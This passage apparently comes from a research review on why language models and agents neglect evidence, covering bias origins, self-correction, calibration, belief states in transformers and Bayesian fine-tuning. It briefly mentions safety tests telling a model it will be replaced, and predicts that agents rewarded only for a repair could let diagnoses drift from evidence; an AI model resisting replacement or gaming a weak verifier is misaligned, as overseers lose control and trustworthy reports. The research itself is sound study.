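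Both studies are consistent with the idea that pretraining influences which biases a model will show and tuning brings them out. A developer who saw only the finished model could reasonably suspect either stage.

The experiment may also underestimate what tuning can do. The researchers saved computing time by training a limited set of added parameters and cutting Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. Their T5 models tuned on Flan averaged 0.10 for belief bias on valid arguments, while Google's fully tuned Flan-T5 scores 0.50. For status quo bias, the preference for leaving things as they are, the figures are 0.19 and 0.86. Their models and Google's both started from T5 and learned from Flan data, so fuller tuning seems to change some biases a lot.

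Another swap experiment gave a similar result for later stages of training. In *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured how models balance honesty against kindness, such as when someone asks about a bad cake. They combined two starting models with two sets of preference data and two training methods. The starting model seemed to have a larger lasting effect than the data or the method. But both starting models were already instruction-tuned, so the difference could have come from their developers' post-training.

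Post-training can also create a bias. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) tracks a preference for harmless options across checkpoints of OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct. The preference stayed flat from the pretrained model through supervised fine-tuning, then jumped during preference training. The "Think" version of OLMo 3 32B went through the same stages but never developed the preference. Its preference data consisted of rankings of reasoning on problems, while the Instruct version's consisted of rankings of chat responses, so the content of the data probably mattered more than the training method.

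Other biases hardly change in post-training. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) reports that a small OLMo 2 model's social-stereotype scores stay between 0.591 and 0.599 from supervised fine-tuning through preference training and reinforcement learning. These results give no reason to expect post-training to affect all biases the same way, and they don't show how it affects the neglect of evidence.

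### Checking and backtracking before reinforcement learning

To use evidence, an agent has to notice when a result contradicts its plan and then change the plan. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) studied two habits of this kind, verification (checking an intermediate result) and backtracking (abandoning an approach that has failed).

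One study gave two pretrained models of about the same size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, identical reinforcement learning on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with similarly low scores, but Qwen ended at about 60% and Llama at about 30%.

Before reinforcement learning, Qwen checked its work and backtracked much more often than Llama did. For instance, it might write that a product was too high and try something else. Reinforcement learning strengthens behavior that appears in successful attempts, so Llama had little of this behavior to strengthen.

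To test this explanation, the researchers first fine-tuned Llama on Countdown solutions that demonstrated these habits. After the same reinforcement learning, it did as well as Qwen. Solutions with the right habits but wrong answers worked equally well. When the examples contained no reasoning, or only meaningless filler of the same length, Llama stayed at 30% to 35%. The improvement evidently came from the habits rather than the correct answers or the extra text.

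The researchers then tried to teach Llama these habits through pretraining. They selected mathematical web pages that showed checking, backtracking and similar behaviour, and had another model rewrite them as questions with worked reasoning. They continued Llama's pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of this text, and Llama again matched Qwen after reinforcement learning. Training on the same amount of mathematics with little of this behaviour brought only limited improvement.

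This is better evidence for the importance of pretraining than the bias scores, because the researchers changed the pretraining data and saw the effect. It also shows that later training can easily make up for what pretraining left out. Eight million tokens were enough, a tiny amount compared with the trillions in ordinary pretraining, and fine-tuning on examples also worked.

Other results mostly agree. *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports that models with weak reasoning in Korean did not learn to correct their own mistakes in Korean through reinforcement learning alone. *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (2025) is a possible exception. It gives examples of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct checking its work and backtracking after reinforcement learning without demonstrations, but that model was larger and could have begun to learn these behaviors during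 Meta's earlier post-training.

Countdown also makes contradictions unusually clear. A total of 280 obviously doesn't match 32, whereas an agent in a laboratory often has to work out whether a result contradicts its hypothesis.

### Errors in the model's own text

A model may fail to correct an error in its own reply even when it can correct the same error in a user's message. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) planted the same mistake either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply. A model that corrects 80% of the errors in the user's message but only 20% of those in its own reply has a "blind spot" of 1 − 20/80, or 75%. The average blind spot for 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%.

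In run 19, Eulig's agent similarly tested a false claim from the prompt but not its own explanation. Kumaran and colleagues' model was also more confident in an answer when the answer was shown as its own.

Tsui attributes the blind spot to post-training data. In five common instruction datasets, the typical example contains no words such as "wait" or "however" that might introduce a correction. In two datasets made from the output of reasoning models, the typical example contains 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,306 of the reasoning examples reduced its blind spot by 76%. The model improved on mathematical errors even though nearly all the examples were about other subjects.

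Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89% on average, without any additional training. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-14B went from 12% correct to 87%, about the same as with it on (84%). The models could already correct the errors but often didn't do so without the added word. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) likewise reports that models without special reasoning training often recover from errors planted in their reasoning.

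These experiments show that post-training can reduce the blind spot, but not that post-training created it. Tsui tested no models that had only been pretrained. The "base model" in his tables had already been through post-training, but without reasoning training. Ordinary pretraining text may also contain too few corrections to teach models to correct errors. Gandhi and colleagues found little checking or backtracking even in web pages about mathematics.

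The effect is also much smaller for natural mistakes. When Tsui presented errors that models had made and left uncorrected as the user's, the models caught only 4% to 11% of them. They may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest.

### Calibration before and after post-training

The clearest harm from post-training is to calibration. A model is calibrated if the answers it gives a probability of 70% are right 70% of the time, and likewise at every other level of confidence. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) measured calibration on multiple-choice questions for six pretrained models and their instruction-tuned versions. They sorted the models' probabilities into ten bands and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy. They also ran each tuned model with and without the chat format, the markers that separate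 the user's text from the assistant's.

| Average gap in percentage points | Pretrained | Tuned, no chat format | Tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 | 12 | 17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6 | 8 | 11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 4 | 24 | 24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 4 | 11 | 14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6 | 38 | 42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10 | 22 | 25 |

The gap grew in all six models, even though the tuned versions answered more questions correctly. Most of the growth came from the training and a little from the chat format. The tuned models were also more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than when it came from the user, by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, depending on how the researchers asked.

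*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley et al., 2025) explains why pretraining produces calibration. Suppose a model gives its top answer a probability of 70% on questions where that answer is right only 60% of the time. Lowering the probability would improve its predictions of the training text, which is what pretraining rewards. Training should find such an easy improvement as long as the model can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer.

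Supervised fine-tuning rewards the same kind of prediction as pretraining, so it should do little damage to calibration. Preference training and reinforcement learning reward something else, and nothing in them keeps the probabilities calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this with three versions of Mistral 7B. The pretrained and supervised fine-tuned versions were fairly well calibrated, and the version with preference training was much worse. These results fit the theory well, though it is only partly proved and this stage-by-stage comparison covers one family of models.

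Having models write out their reasoning also worsened calibration, even in pretrained models. In mathematics, pretrained models became underconfident because they can't predict their final answer until they have worked it out. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds that most benchmarks score "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer, which encourages developers to train models that guess confidently.

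Overconfidence can make a model seem to ignore evidence even if it updates correctly. If post-training had raised the agent's initial confidence in the ion example from 80% to 99%, a correct update would have lowered it to 91% instead of 29%.

But good calibration doesn't guarantee that a model updates well on new evidence. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated but uses no evidence. Imran and colleagues found that pretrained models shifted less than half as far as they should have, and Laubrock found that post-training changed how models weigh stated priors. So we can't conclude from the calibration results that pretrained models handle new evidence well and that post-training makes them worse at it.

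### From questionnaires to agents

Most of these results come from single answers to short prompts. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* that such answers poorly predict what the same model does as an agent. They discuss safety tests, but the four differences they describe also apply to bias tests.

The inputs in these tests differ from what an agent sees. A questionnaire might tell a model outright that its developer will replace it tomorrow, while an agent would have to work this out from an email among messages about lunch and a fire-safety policy. Similarly, the anchoring test puts the misleading number right before the question, but an agent's anchor may be a tool result from forty messages earlier.

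The possible outputs also differ. The anchoring test offers a fixed list of percentages, but an agent can put off its decision and run another experiment. The third difference is that an agent's actions change what it sees next. In Xiao and Yu's experiment, a wrong hint made the GPT-5.6 models search for the suggested name, and they then found less evidence against it. A small bias in the first step can grow this way, or a later result can correct it, but a test with one answer can't show either.

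The fourth difference is that an agent often writes out its reasoning over many steps, and reasoning can change the result considerably, as it did in Park and colleagues' tests.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their evidence preliminary and treat the question as open. The experiments on evidence-seeking lend some support to their doubts, because models that did badly in one simple game often did well in another. If results don't carry over between two games, there is little reason to expect a score on a management questionnaire to predict how an agent will treat a failed experiment.

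The models in the swap experiment were especially unlike agents. They had no reinforcement learning for reasoning, and the researchers tuned T5 on inputs of at most 1,024 tokens and answers of at most 128, which is too short for most agent runs. To find out where agents' neglect of evidence comes from, someone would have to repeat the swap with current open models. They would apply the same two post-training programmes separately to each of two pretrained models, using several seeds, and then have the resulting models investigate simulated systems like Gogleva and colleagues', where the experimenter knows which results matter.

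## What theory and small models say about architecture

Nearly every model discussed so far is a transformer, including both models in the experiment that swapped instruction data, so the architecture could be why they ignore evidence. Retraining has fixed particular faults in particular tasks without changing the architecture. To look for a more general limit, researchers train small networks on artificial data, for which they can calculate the correct belief at every step.

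### Why prediction requires a belief

The artificial data usually come from a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random between hidden states and emits a token at each move. An observer sees only the tokens. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example that repeats a 0, a 1 and a random digit, with three hidden states, one for each place in the cycle.

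Suppose an observer knows the rules but not the starting state, so each state has a probability of 1/3. The first token is a 1. The fixed 1 always produces a 1, and the random digit does so half the time, so the odds are 2 to 1 that the token came from the fixed 1. The random digit follows the fixed 1, and the fixed 0 follows the random digit, so the observer should give a probability of 2/3 to the random digit coming next and 1/3 to the fixed 0. If the second token is also a 1, it can't be the fixed 0, so the observer knows it was the random digit.

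Each of these updates is Bayes' rule followed by a step forward:

new probability of state j = sum over all states i of (old probability of i × probability of emitting the token and moving from i to j) / overall probability of the token

The full list of probabilities, called the belief state, contains more than the odds of the next token. At the start, the observer gives 0 and 1 equal chances. After seeing a 0 and then a 1, the observer again gives them equal chances, but now because the random digit must be next, followed by a fixed 0 and a fixed 1. A network that treated these two situations as the same would predict the later tokens badly. Good prediction therefore depends on the belief state, although a transformer could in principle recompute it from the text each time instead of storing it.

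### Belief states inside small networks

Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three tokens. For every possible input, they calculated the correct belief state, which is the probability of each hidden state given that input. They then used linear regression to predict these probabilities from the network's residual stream, the list of 64 numbers that each layer reads and adds to.

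The correct belief states of Mess3 form a fractal when plotted in a triangle, and the regression recovered the same fractal from the network's activations. The pattern emerged gradually during training, and a regression fitted to 20% of the inputs also worked on the other 80%. When the researchers shuffled which belief belonged to which input, the pattern collapsed to a point, so the fractal was not an artifact of the regression.

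Another process emits two random bits and then a third that depends on whether the first two differ. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token prediction. Distances between the correct belief states explained 95% of the variation in distances between the network's representations, while distances between next-token predictions explained only 31%. The network had kept information useful only for later predictions, although the researchers had to combine the activations of all its layers to find it.

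*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) compares a small transformer's uncertainty about the next token with the exact Bayesian value. The two were almost identical on sequences of 20 tokens, the length used in training, and the error grew gradually on sequences of 30 and 50 tokens. Matching the uncertainty is a weaker test than matching the probabilities, because two predictions can be equally uncertain and still differ. Even so, this result and those of Shai and colleagues make it very unlikely that transformers have a general inability to update correctly.

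### How attention approximates Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule works step by step, with each belief built from the previous one. Attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions, instead takes a weighted sum over all the earlier positions at once. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out how a one-layer transformer deals with this mismatch. In Mess3, its attention starts from the average belief and adds a separate correction for each token:

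belief = P(state) + sum over tokens seen of [P(state now, given that token alone) − P(state)]

Older tokens get smaller corrections because the hidden state may have changed since. In one version of Mess3, the state stays the same 70% of the time and moves to each of the other two 15% of the time. A correction therefore shrinks by a factor of 0.55 with each step back, and the network's attention weights followed this decay closely.

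The trouble with a sum is that it takes no account of what the other tokens have already established. If each token matches the hidden state 60% of the time, the two methods give:

| Tokens seen | Exact belief in state A | Belief in A from the sum |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 60% |
| A, A | 73% | 75% |
| A, A, A | 79% | 83% |
| A, A, A, B | 41% (B: 44%) | 47% (B: 46%) |

As agreeing tokens accumulate, the sum increasingly overstates the support they provide. When a B arrives, exact updating makes B slightly more probable than A, but the sum still ranks A higher. An agent that updated this way would seem to cling to its first hypothesis.

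But the layer has a second part, the multilayer perceptron, which then processes each position separately. In Piotrowski and colleagues' networks, it largely corrected the error by stretching and compressing the sums so that the final activations closely matched the exact beliefs.

They also found a case that one attention head can't handle. If the hidden state usually changes at every step, a token that suggests the current state is A also suggests that it won't be A one step later and will be A again after two. The corrections have to alternate in sign, but attention weights can't be negative. A network with a single head represented the beliefs incompletely and made worse predictions. Adding a second head solved the problem. This architectural limit seems unlikely to matter in a current language model, which has many heads in each of its many layers.

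Piotrowski and colleagues studied only small networks and a process in which every sequence of tokens is possible, which is far from true of language.

### Language models on the same problem

A pre-trained language model that encounters an unfamiliar process has to work out the process's rules as well as its current state. In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested 12 open models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on streams of tokens from 75 hidden Markov models, without training them on the task. As the streams grew longer, the language models' predictions generally approached those of an observer who knew the exact rules, though not in all settings.

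The team could read the correct belief state from the activations of Qwen3-1.7B at almost every layer. To test whether the model used it, they ran the model on one stream, replaced some of its activations with those from a stream that called for a different belief, and checked whether the prediction shifted to match the new belief. It did when they replaced activations in the later layers. In the first three layers, for a process with noisy tokens and a slowly changing state, the belief was easy to read, but replacing the activations didn't shift the prediction to match.

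OLMo-2-1B, which predicted poorly, also had an easily readable belief state, but even replacing the whole activation didn't move its predictions towards the new belief. This resembles an agent that has a result in its history but never uses it in its answer. Experiments that only read beliefs from activations therefore can't show whether the model uses those beliefs.

Dai and colleagues conclude that language models don't carry out the optimal step-by-step inference. The models' behaviour fits better with an approximation based on a limited window of recent tokens, even where older tokens would improve the prediction.

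How much harm a short window does depends on how quickly old evidence loses its value. In the version of Mess3 described above, a token's influence falls below 1% after eight steps, so a short window loses almost nothing. In Dai and colleagues' slowly changing process, a token's influence is still about 43% after eight steps. A short window would do serious harm to an agent looking for the cause of a fault, because the hidden state doesn't change and a decisive result from forty messages ago is still just as relevant.

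A fixed cause makes the problem easier in another respect, because the exact update is a simple sum in log-odds, which suits attention well. The network still has to work out the likelihood ratios, and Gogleva and colleagues found that models have trouble doing so. Some of Dai and colleagues' 75 processes have an unchanging state, but their detailed comparison of the models' internals uses two processes whose state changes.

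They also prove that a transformer with enough layers can carry out each of the three types of algorithm that best matched the models' behaviour. In one construction, the number of layers needed grows with the logarithm of the sequence length, so doubling the length adds only a fixed number. The proof doesn't rule out that a shallower network could do the same. An agent can also get some recursion from outside the network by writing down its current belief and reading it at the next step. In the coin experiments, models that wrote down the counts gave earlier tosses nearly the right weight.

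Balcells and colleagues (2026) found in *Large language models develop belief state geometry in-context* that open language models reconstruct the belief state of an unfamiliar process from its stream of tokens alone, and that this state affects their predictions. The reconstructed state includes parts that matter only for tokens after the next one. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) also report in *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* that open models' belief states affect their predictions.

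All these streams are meaningless sequences of symbols, but *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) describes a way to run the same test on readable text. While one model writes, the researchers push its activations in one of eight directions, which represent the states of a hidden variable. At each token, the variable has a 95% chance of keeping its state, so it stays in a state for about 20 tokens on average before moving to a neighbouring one. Because the researchers control the variable, they can calculate the probability that an ideal reader should assign to each state at every token. They then compare these probabilities with the ones represented inside a second model trained on the text.

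### Do transformers favour what comes first?

Language models use a causal mask, which lets each token draw only on itself and earlier tokens. This gives early tokens an advantage that grows with depth. If a sequence has three tokens and each attends equally to itself and every earlier token, a third of the last token's content comes from the first token after one layer. That share rises to 61% after two layers, because the second token already contains part of the first, and to 79% after three.

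Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, prove that this happens under much more general conditions. As the number of layers grows, the share from the first token approaches 100%, whatever the tokens mean. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) gives a formula for the case of equal attention. With H layers, the influence of a token at relative position x, where 0 is the start of the text and 1 the end, is:

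influence = (ln(1/x))^(H−1) / (H−1)!

With one layer, every position has an influence of 1. With two layers, a token 1% of the way through the text has an influence of 4.6, and a token halfway through has 0.69. The formula doesn't depend on training, so the bias toward early tokens would be present before training begins.

Both results leave out residual connections, which let each token keep its earlier content from layer to layer. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) includes them and finds that the collapse onto the first token is no longer inevitable. With a realistic, finite number of layers, influence is often U-shaped, strongest at the start and the end. Methods of encoding the distance between tokens also tend to favour recent ones.

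In experiments, the mask matters. Wu and colleagues trained small networks to find the item in a list that matched a query, with the match equally likely to be anywhere in the list. Deeper networks were more biased towards early positions. The training data also mattered, because accuracy dipped for the middle of the list only when matches in the training examples were more common at both ends.

*Mitigate Position Bias in Large Language Models via Scaling a Single Dimension* (2024) found internal signals in language models that track a token's position and influence attention. Preventing tokens 400 to 600 from attending to the first 400 changed these signals greatly, while changing the same tokens' position numbers had only a minor effect.

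This probably explains only a small part of anchoring. The first tokens in an agent's history are usually its instructions, so the theory predicts extra influence for the prompt more clearly than for the first search result. The mask is also the same whether or not a model has to search, yet in Xiao and Yu's experiments the order of the evidence mattered far more when models had to search. The mask also cannot explain why Kumaran and colleagues' model held less firmly to an answer attributed to another model. Claude Mythos 5 responded best to a reminder placed right before its next action, which is a bias toward recent text.

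### What post-training does to a belief state

Even if pretraining can produce a good belief state, post-training might damage it or teach the model to ignore it. Li and colleagues tested this in artificial worlds where they knew in advance which information the reward depended on.

The hidden state in the main world has two parts, a task variable and a nuisance variable, each with three values. The reward depends on the task variable. The nuisance variable affects the tokens but not the reward. Each token combines one of three task symbols with one of two nuisance symbols, which makes six tokens. The nuisance variable's first two values each strongly favour one nuisance symbol, and its third gives each symbol half the time.

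Some of the information about the nuisance variable affects the next token, and some affects only later tokens. For example, being certain of the third value and being split evenly between the first two both make the two nuisance symbols equally likely to come next, but they lead to different predictions for later tokens.

Li and colleagues first trained small transformers on these streams until their predictions were almost optimal. In post-training, the network had to choose one of the six tokens when it saw a special query token, and it received a reward of 1 if the task symbol was right. Two tokens therefore always earned the reward. The pretrained network preferred whichever of the two better fitted its belief about the nuisance variable, and the reward neither reinforced nor discouraged that preference.

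They then asked three questions about the nuisance information:

- Is it still represented? They measured how well a linear regression could recover it from the activations.
- Do decisions still use it? They compared pairs of streams with the same task symbols but different nuisance symbols, and measured how much the network's choice probabilities changed.
- How much space does it take up? They measured its share of the variance in the activations.

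Information is "erased" if it is no longer represented, "rerouted" if it is represented but decisions no longer use it, and "rescaled" if the network still represents and uses it but gives it a smaller share of the variance. These are the results relative to the pretrained network, with ranges where a row covers several methods:

| Post-training | Represented: affects next token | Represented: affects only later tokens | Used in decisions | Share of variance |
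|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, strong anchor (β = 1) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| Weaker anchor | 0.98–1.00 | 0.85–0.92 | 0.78–0.92 | 0.13–0.18 |
| Reinforcement learning, no anchor | 0.97 | 0.77–0.81 | 0.53–0.67 | 0.07–0.10 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.96–0.98 | 0.59–0.75 | 0.15–0.22 | 0.03–0.13 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, long training with weight decay | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.06 | 0.002 |

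The clearest comparison is between two networks that earned almost the same reward, 0.69, so higher reward can't explain the difference between them. After supervised fine-tuning, the information that affects the next token was 98% as decodable as before, but the use of nuisance information in decisions had fallen to 15%. After reinforcement learning with a strong anchor, the use of nuisance information remained at 100%.

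Information was almost completely erased only in a stress test with ten times as much training and strong weight decay, which steadily shrinks the network's parameters. Even then, this happened only to information that neither the reward nor the next token depended on. A much smaller share of the variance usually did not mean that the information had been erased. In 153 of the 172 runs in which the share fell below a tenth of its original value, the information was still at least 90% as decodable as before.

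Training may still make information about the nuisance variable harder to use again. Li and colleagues froze the networks and trained a new output to read that variable. The new output reached the target in 154 to 244 steps with the pretrained networks and in 233 to 432 steps after anchored training, but it did not reach the target within 2,000 steps after supervised fine-tuning.

### Why the anchor preserves a preference

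The anchor is a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model, which serves as the reference. Training maximises the expected reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new probabilities are from the reference's. The best possible policy is:

new probability = reference probability × e^(reward/β) / normalising constant

Suppose the reference gives three answers probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The first two earn a reward of 1 and the third earns nothing. With β = 1:

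| Answer | Reference | Reward | Reference × e^reward | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.60 | 1 | 1.63 | 0.69 |
| Second | 0.20 | 1 | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| Third | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.08 |

The probabilities of the first two answers are multiplied by the same number, so the first stays three times as likely as the second. This is also true with a weaker anchor of β = 0.1, where the three probabilities become 0.75, 0.25 and about 0.00001.

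Now suppose that with different nuisance symbols, the reference would have made the second answer three times as likely as the first. The new policy would do the same, so its decisions still depend on the nuisance information. The trained networks behaved as the formula predicts.

Without the penalty, any split between the two correct answers earns the same reward. The small transformers in the main world settled on one token per class, regardless of the nuisance symbols. In supervised fine-tuning, the demonstrator knew the task variable and always named the same token for each value, so the network learned to ignore the nuisance variable. If the demonstrator had instead chosen between the tokens as the reference does, supervised training would have taught the network to keep the reference's preference.

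Li and colleagues note that most current recipes for reinforcement learning on checkable problems omit the anchor. In their worlds, GRPO, a common method for such training, kept the reference's preferences only when β was above a threshold, which lay between 0.003 and 0.02.

### The same tests on another architecture and on language models

Li and colleagues also trained GRUs, an older type of network that reads one token at a time and updates a single state as it goes. Trained on the same data as the transformers, the GRUs also learned to predict almost optimally. In 48 further supervised fine-tuning runs across several worlds and both designs, the use of nuisance information in decisions always fell to 35% or less, although most of that information remained decodable. So in these worlds, the neglect came from what the training rewarded, and replacing the transformer with a GRU didn't prevent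 it.

The results for language models partly agree with those for small transformers. In three pairs of Qwen models, the belief state for an unfamiliar process was about as decodable after the developer's post-training as before it. Li and colleagues then applied their own reinforcement learning to two pretrained Qwen3 models, again rewarding only the class of the answer. With an anchor, the models' preferences between equally rewarded answers returned to those of the pretrained model, though this took thousands of steps when the anchor was weak. Without an anchor, the preferences became ten to twenty times stronger in log-odds, whereas in the small transformers they collapsed. The reason for this difference is unknown.

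The pretrained Qwen3 models already underweighted the information, moving their log-odds between the tied answers only 63% to 72% as far as Bayes' rule requires. This fits what Imran and colleagues found in other pretrained models. An anchor preserves this kind of error too, because it keeps whatever use the reference makes of the information.

### From nuisance information to neglected evidence

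The experiment shows that post-training can stop a network from using information that it still represents. It is much less certain that this happens in agents. The reward in Li and colleagues' experiment did not depend on the nuisance variable, whereas the evidence that agents neglect usually matters to the task. If a result determines which answer is correct, ignoring it should lower the reward, so reinforcement learning should discourage ignoring it.

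One of their other worlds is closer to this situation, because the network needs its belief about the nuisance variable to interpret later tokens about the task variable. In that world, the GRUs kept using the nuisance information to update their state after every type of post-training. In the main world, the information that did not affect the next token did not affect anything later either. Supervised fine-tuning there cut the use of that information in updating to about 1%, although half of it remained decodable.

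The parallel with agents is closer when a verifier checks less than the agent was supposed to find out. In the G008 run, a reward for the repair alone would have been the same for right and wrong diagnoses, just as Li and colleagues' reward was the same for two tokens. Under unanchored training, the diagnosis could then drift away from the evidence. This is a prediction from the theory that nobody has tested on agents. Each decision in Li and colleagues' worlds also takes a single step and doesn't affect the network's next input, whereas an agent that ignores one result may then choose the wrong experiment.

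## Training models to update correctly

If retraining gets a model to update correctly, its architecture wasn't preventing it from doing so. Jhaveri and colleagues trained models on careful play, and Park and colleagues trained them on withdrawn reasons. Both methods helped, but mostly in narrow tasks. Other teams have based the training signal on Bayes' rule.

### Imitating an ideal Bayesian

In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) had models play a travel agent. A simulated user has hidden preferences about departure time, duration, number of stops and price. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user wanted. There are only 624 possible users, so a program called the Bayesian Assistant can keep a probability for each and update it by Bayes' rule after every round.

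Most models learned little from the user's choices. Gemma 2 9B recommended the right flight 37% of the time after one round and 37% after five, while random guessing would give 33%. The Bayesian Assistant improved from 58% to 81%. Neither prompting the models to reason step by step nor giving them 30 rounds made a meaningful difference.

The team then fine-tuned three models on sample conversations, ten for each possible user. One version of each model was trained to imitate the Bayesian Assistant, and the other to imitate an "oracle" that knew the user's preferences and always recommended the right flight.

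| Right flight after one round, after five | Before training | Trained on correct answers | Trained on the Bayesian Assistant's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37%, 37% | 50%, 61% | 57%, 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36%, 38% | 48%, 62% | 57%, 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37%, 37% | 43%, 53% | 55%, 68% |

The models learned more from the Bayesian Assistant, which was often wrong, than from an oracle that was always right. The correct answer depends on user preferences that the model can't know yet. Suppose the user's choices so far make flight 1 the best guess, with a 60% chance of being right. The Bayesian Assistant always recommends flight 1 in this situation, but the oracle recommends a different flight in 40% of the examples. Qiu and colleagues expected the model to learn to stay uncertain from the Bayesian Assistant's educated guesses. The guesses may also just be less noisy training data,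 since with enough examples the oracle's answers should average out to nearly the same advice.

The training carried over to tasks the models hadn't practised. When Gemma had to recommend hotels, its final accuracy was 37% before training, 53% after training on correct answers and 66% after Bayesian teaching. In a shopping task with descriptions of real products, the figures were 54%, 61% and 73%. Training directly on the shopping task worked even better. All these tasks involve inferring somebody's preferences from their choices, so the results don't show that the same training would help an agent find a faulty gene.

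### What the training changed inside the model

In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) tried to read each of the three Gemma versions' beliefs about the user from its activations, much as Shai and colleagues did with small transformers. They found almost no sign of such a belief in the original model, a clear sign after Bayesian teaching and a weaker one after training on correct answers.

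To test whether the models used these beliefs, the researchers blended in activations typical of a particular preference, such as a strong liking for low prices. A model that relies on its belief should then change its recommendation when the new preference favors a different flight, and otherwise keep it. The Bayesian-taught model did this 77% of the time, with both kinds of case weighted equally. The model trained on correct answers did so 52% of the time, which is about chance.

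They also used the exact formula to calculate the best recommendation from the belief they had read from each model. This raised the Bayesian-taught model's agreement with the Bayesian Assistant only from 84% to 86%, but it raised agreement for the model trained on correct answers from 69% to 78%. So the model trained on correct answers had information about the user that it didn't fully use, though part of its nine-point gain may come from the formula comparing the flights without arithmetic errors.

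### Stating one belief and acting on another

A model can form a good belief and still choose badly. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates errors in belief from errors in choice by asking for both a probability and a decision, and calculates the loss from each.

Suppose a missed hailstorm carries a loss of 7, a false alarm carries a loss of 3, and the probability of hail given the evidence is 20%. A warning then has an expected loss of 0.8 × 3 = 2.4, and no warning has an expected loss of 0.2 × 7 = 1.4. The model should not issue a warning, because doing so raises the expected loss by 1.0. With these losses, a warning is worthwhile only if the probability of hail is above 30%.

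| Stated probability | Decision | Loss due to the belief | Loss due to the choice | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | warning | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 20% | warning | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 50% | no warning | 1.0 | −1.0 | 0 |

In the last row, the model makes the right decision despite its stated belief. This can happen if it acts on a different belief from the one it reports.

The team trained Qwen3-8B, a model that had already been through post-training, by reinforcement learning with four reward schemes. The reward for beliefs was:

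reward = 1 − (stated probability − correct probability)²

In the hail example, an answer of 20% gets a belief reward of 1 and an answer of 50% gets 0.91. The decision reward falls as the expected loss rises. A third scheme used the belief reward for half the training examples and the decision reward for the rest. In the fourth, the model gave a probability and then made a decision in the same conversation, and the second reward depended on whether the decision fitted that probability.

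One of the tasks was forecasting hail from a short description of the weather, with correct probabilities from a network of 56 variables designed by experts. The table gives the change in loss, in percentage points of the largest possible loss:

| What the training rewarded | Loss due to beliefs | Total loss, belief and decision in separate conversations | Total loss, decision after stating the belief |
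|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | −12.5 | −2.4 | −11.1 |
| Decisions | −2.0 | −18.4 | −3.2 |
| Beliefs or decisions, half each | −13.6 | −15.9 | −12.3 |
| Beliefs, and decisions that fit them | −13.6 | −0.8 | −12.2 |

Rewarding accurate beliefs made the model's stated beliefs much more accurate but hardly improved its decisions, unless it could see its stated belief when it decided. Rewarding good decisions greatly improved them but left the stated beliefs almost as wrong as before. Only the half-and-half training improved both beliefs and decisions whether or not the model could see its stated belief. Results were broadly similar when the models assessed patients from clinical notes. In a third task, where the evidence was a table of 300 past cases, rewarding beliefs reduced the total loss by 3.1 points and rewarding decisions reduced it by 1.5, although the uncertainty ranges overlap.

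Sun and colleagues suspect that rewarding decisions taught the model to decide without using its beliefs. For example, it could compare the costs with the usual frequency of hail and pay little attention to the day's weather. But they tested decisions under nine different cost ratios, and a model that decides well under all nine must have something that works like a good probability. The training may have improved a belief that the model acts on but doesn't report. One could check by finding the cost ratio at which the trained model switches from a warning to no warning, which reveals the probability it acts on. The team did this for several untrained models.

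The improvements carried over to cost ratios left out of training and to decisions with a third option, to defer. They also largely replicated in Llama 3.1 8B. But the team trained separately for each task and left for later work the question of transfer between subjects, such as from weather to medicine.

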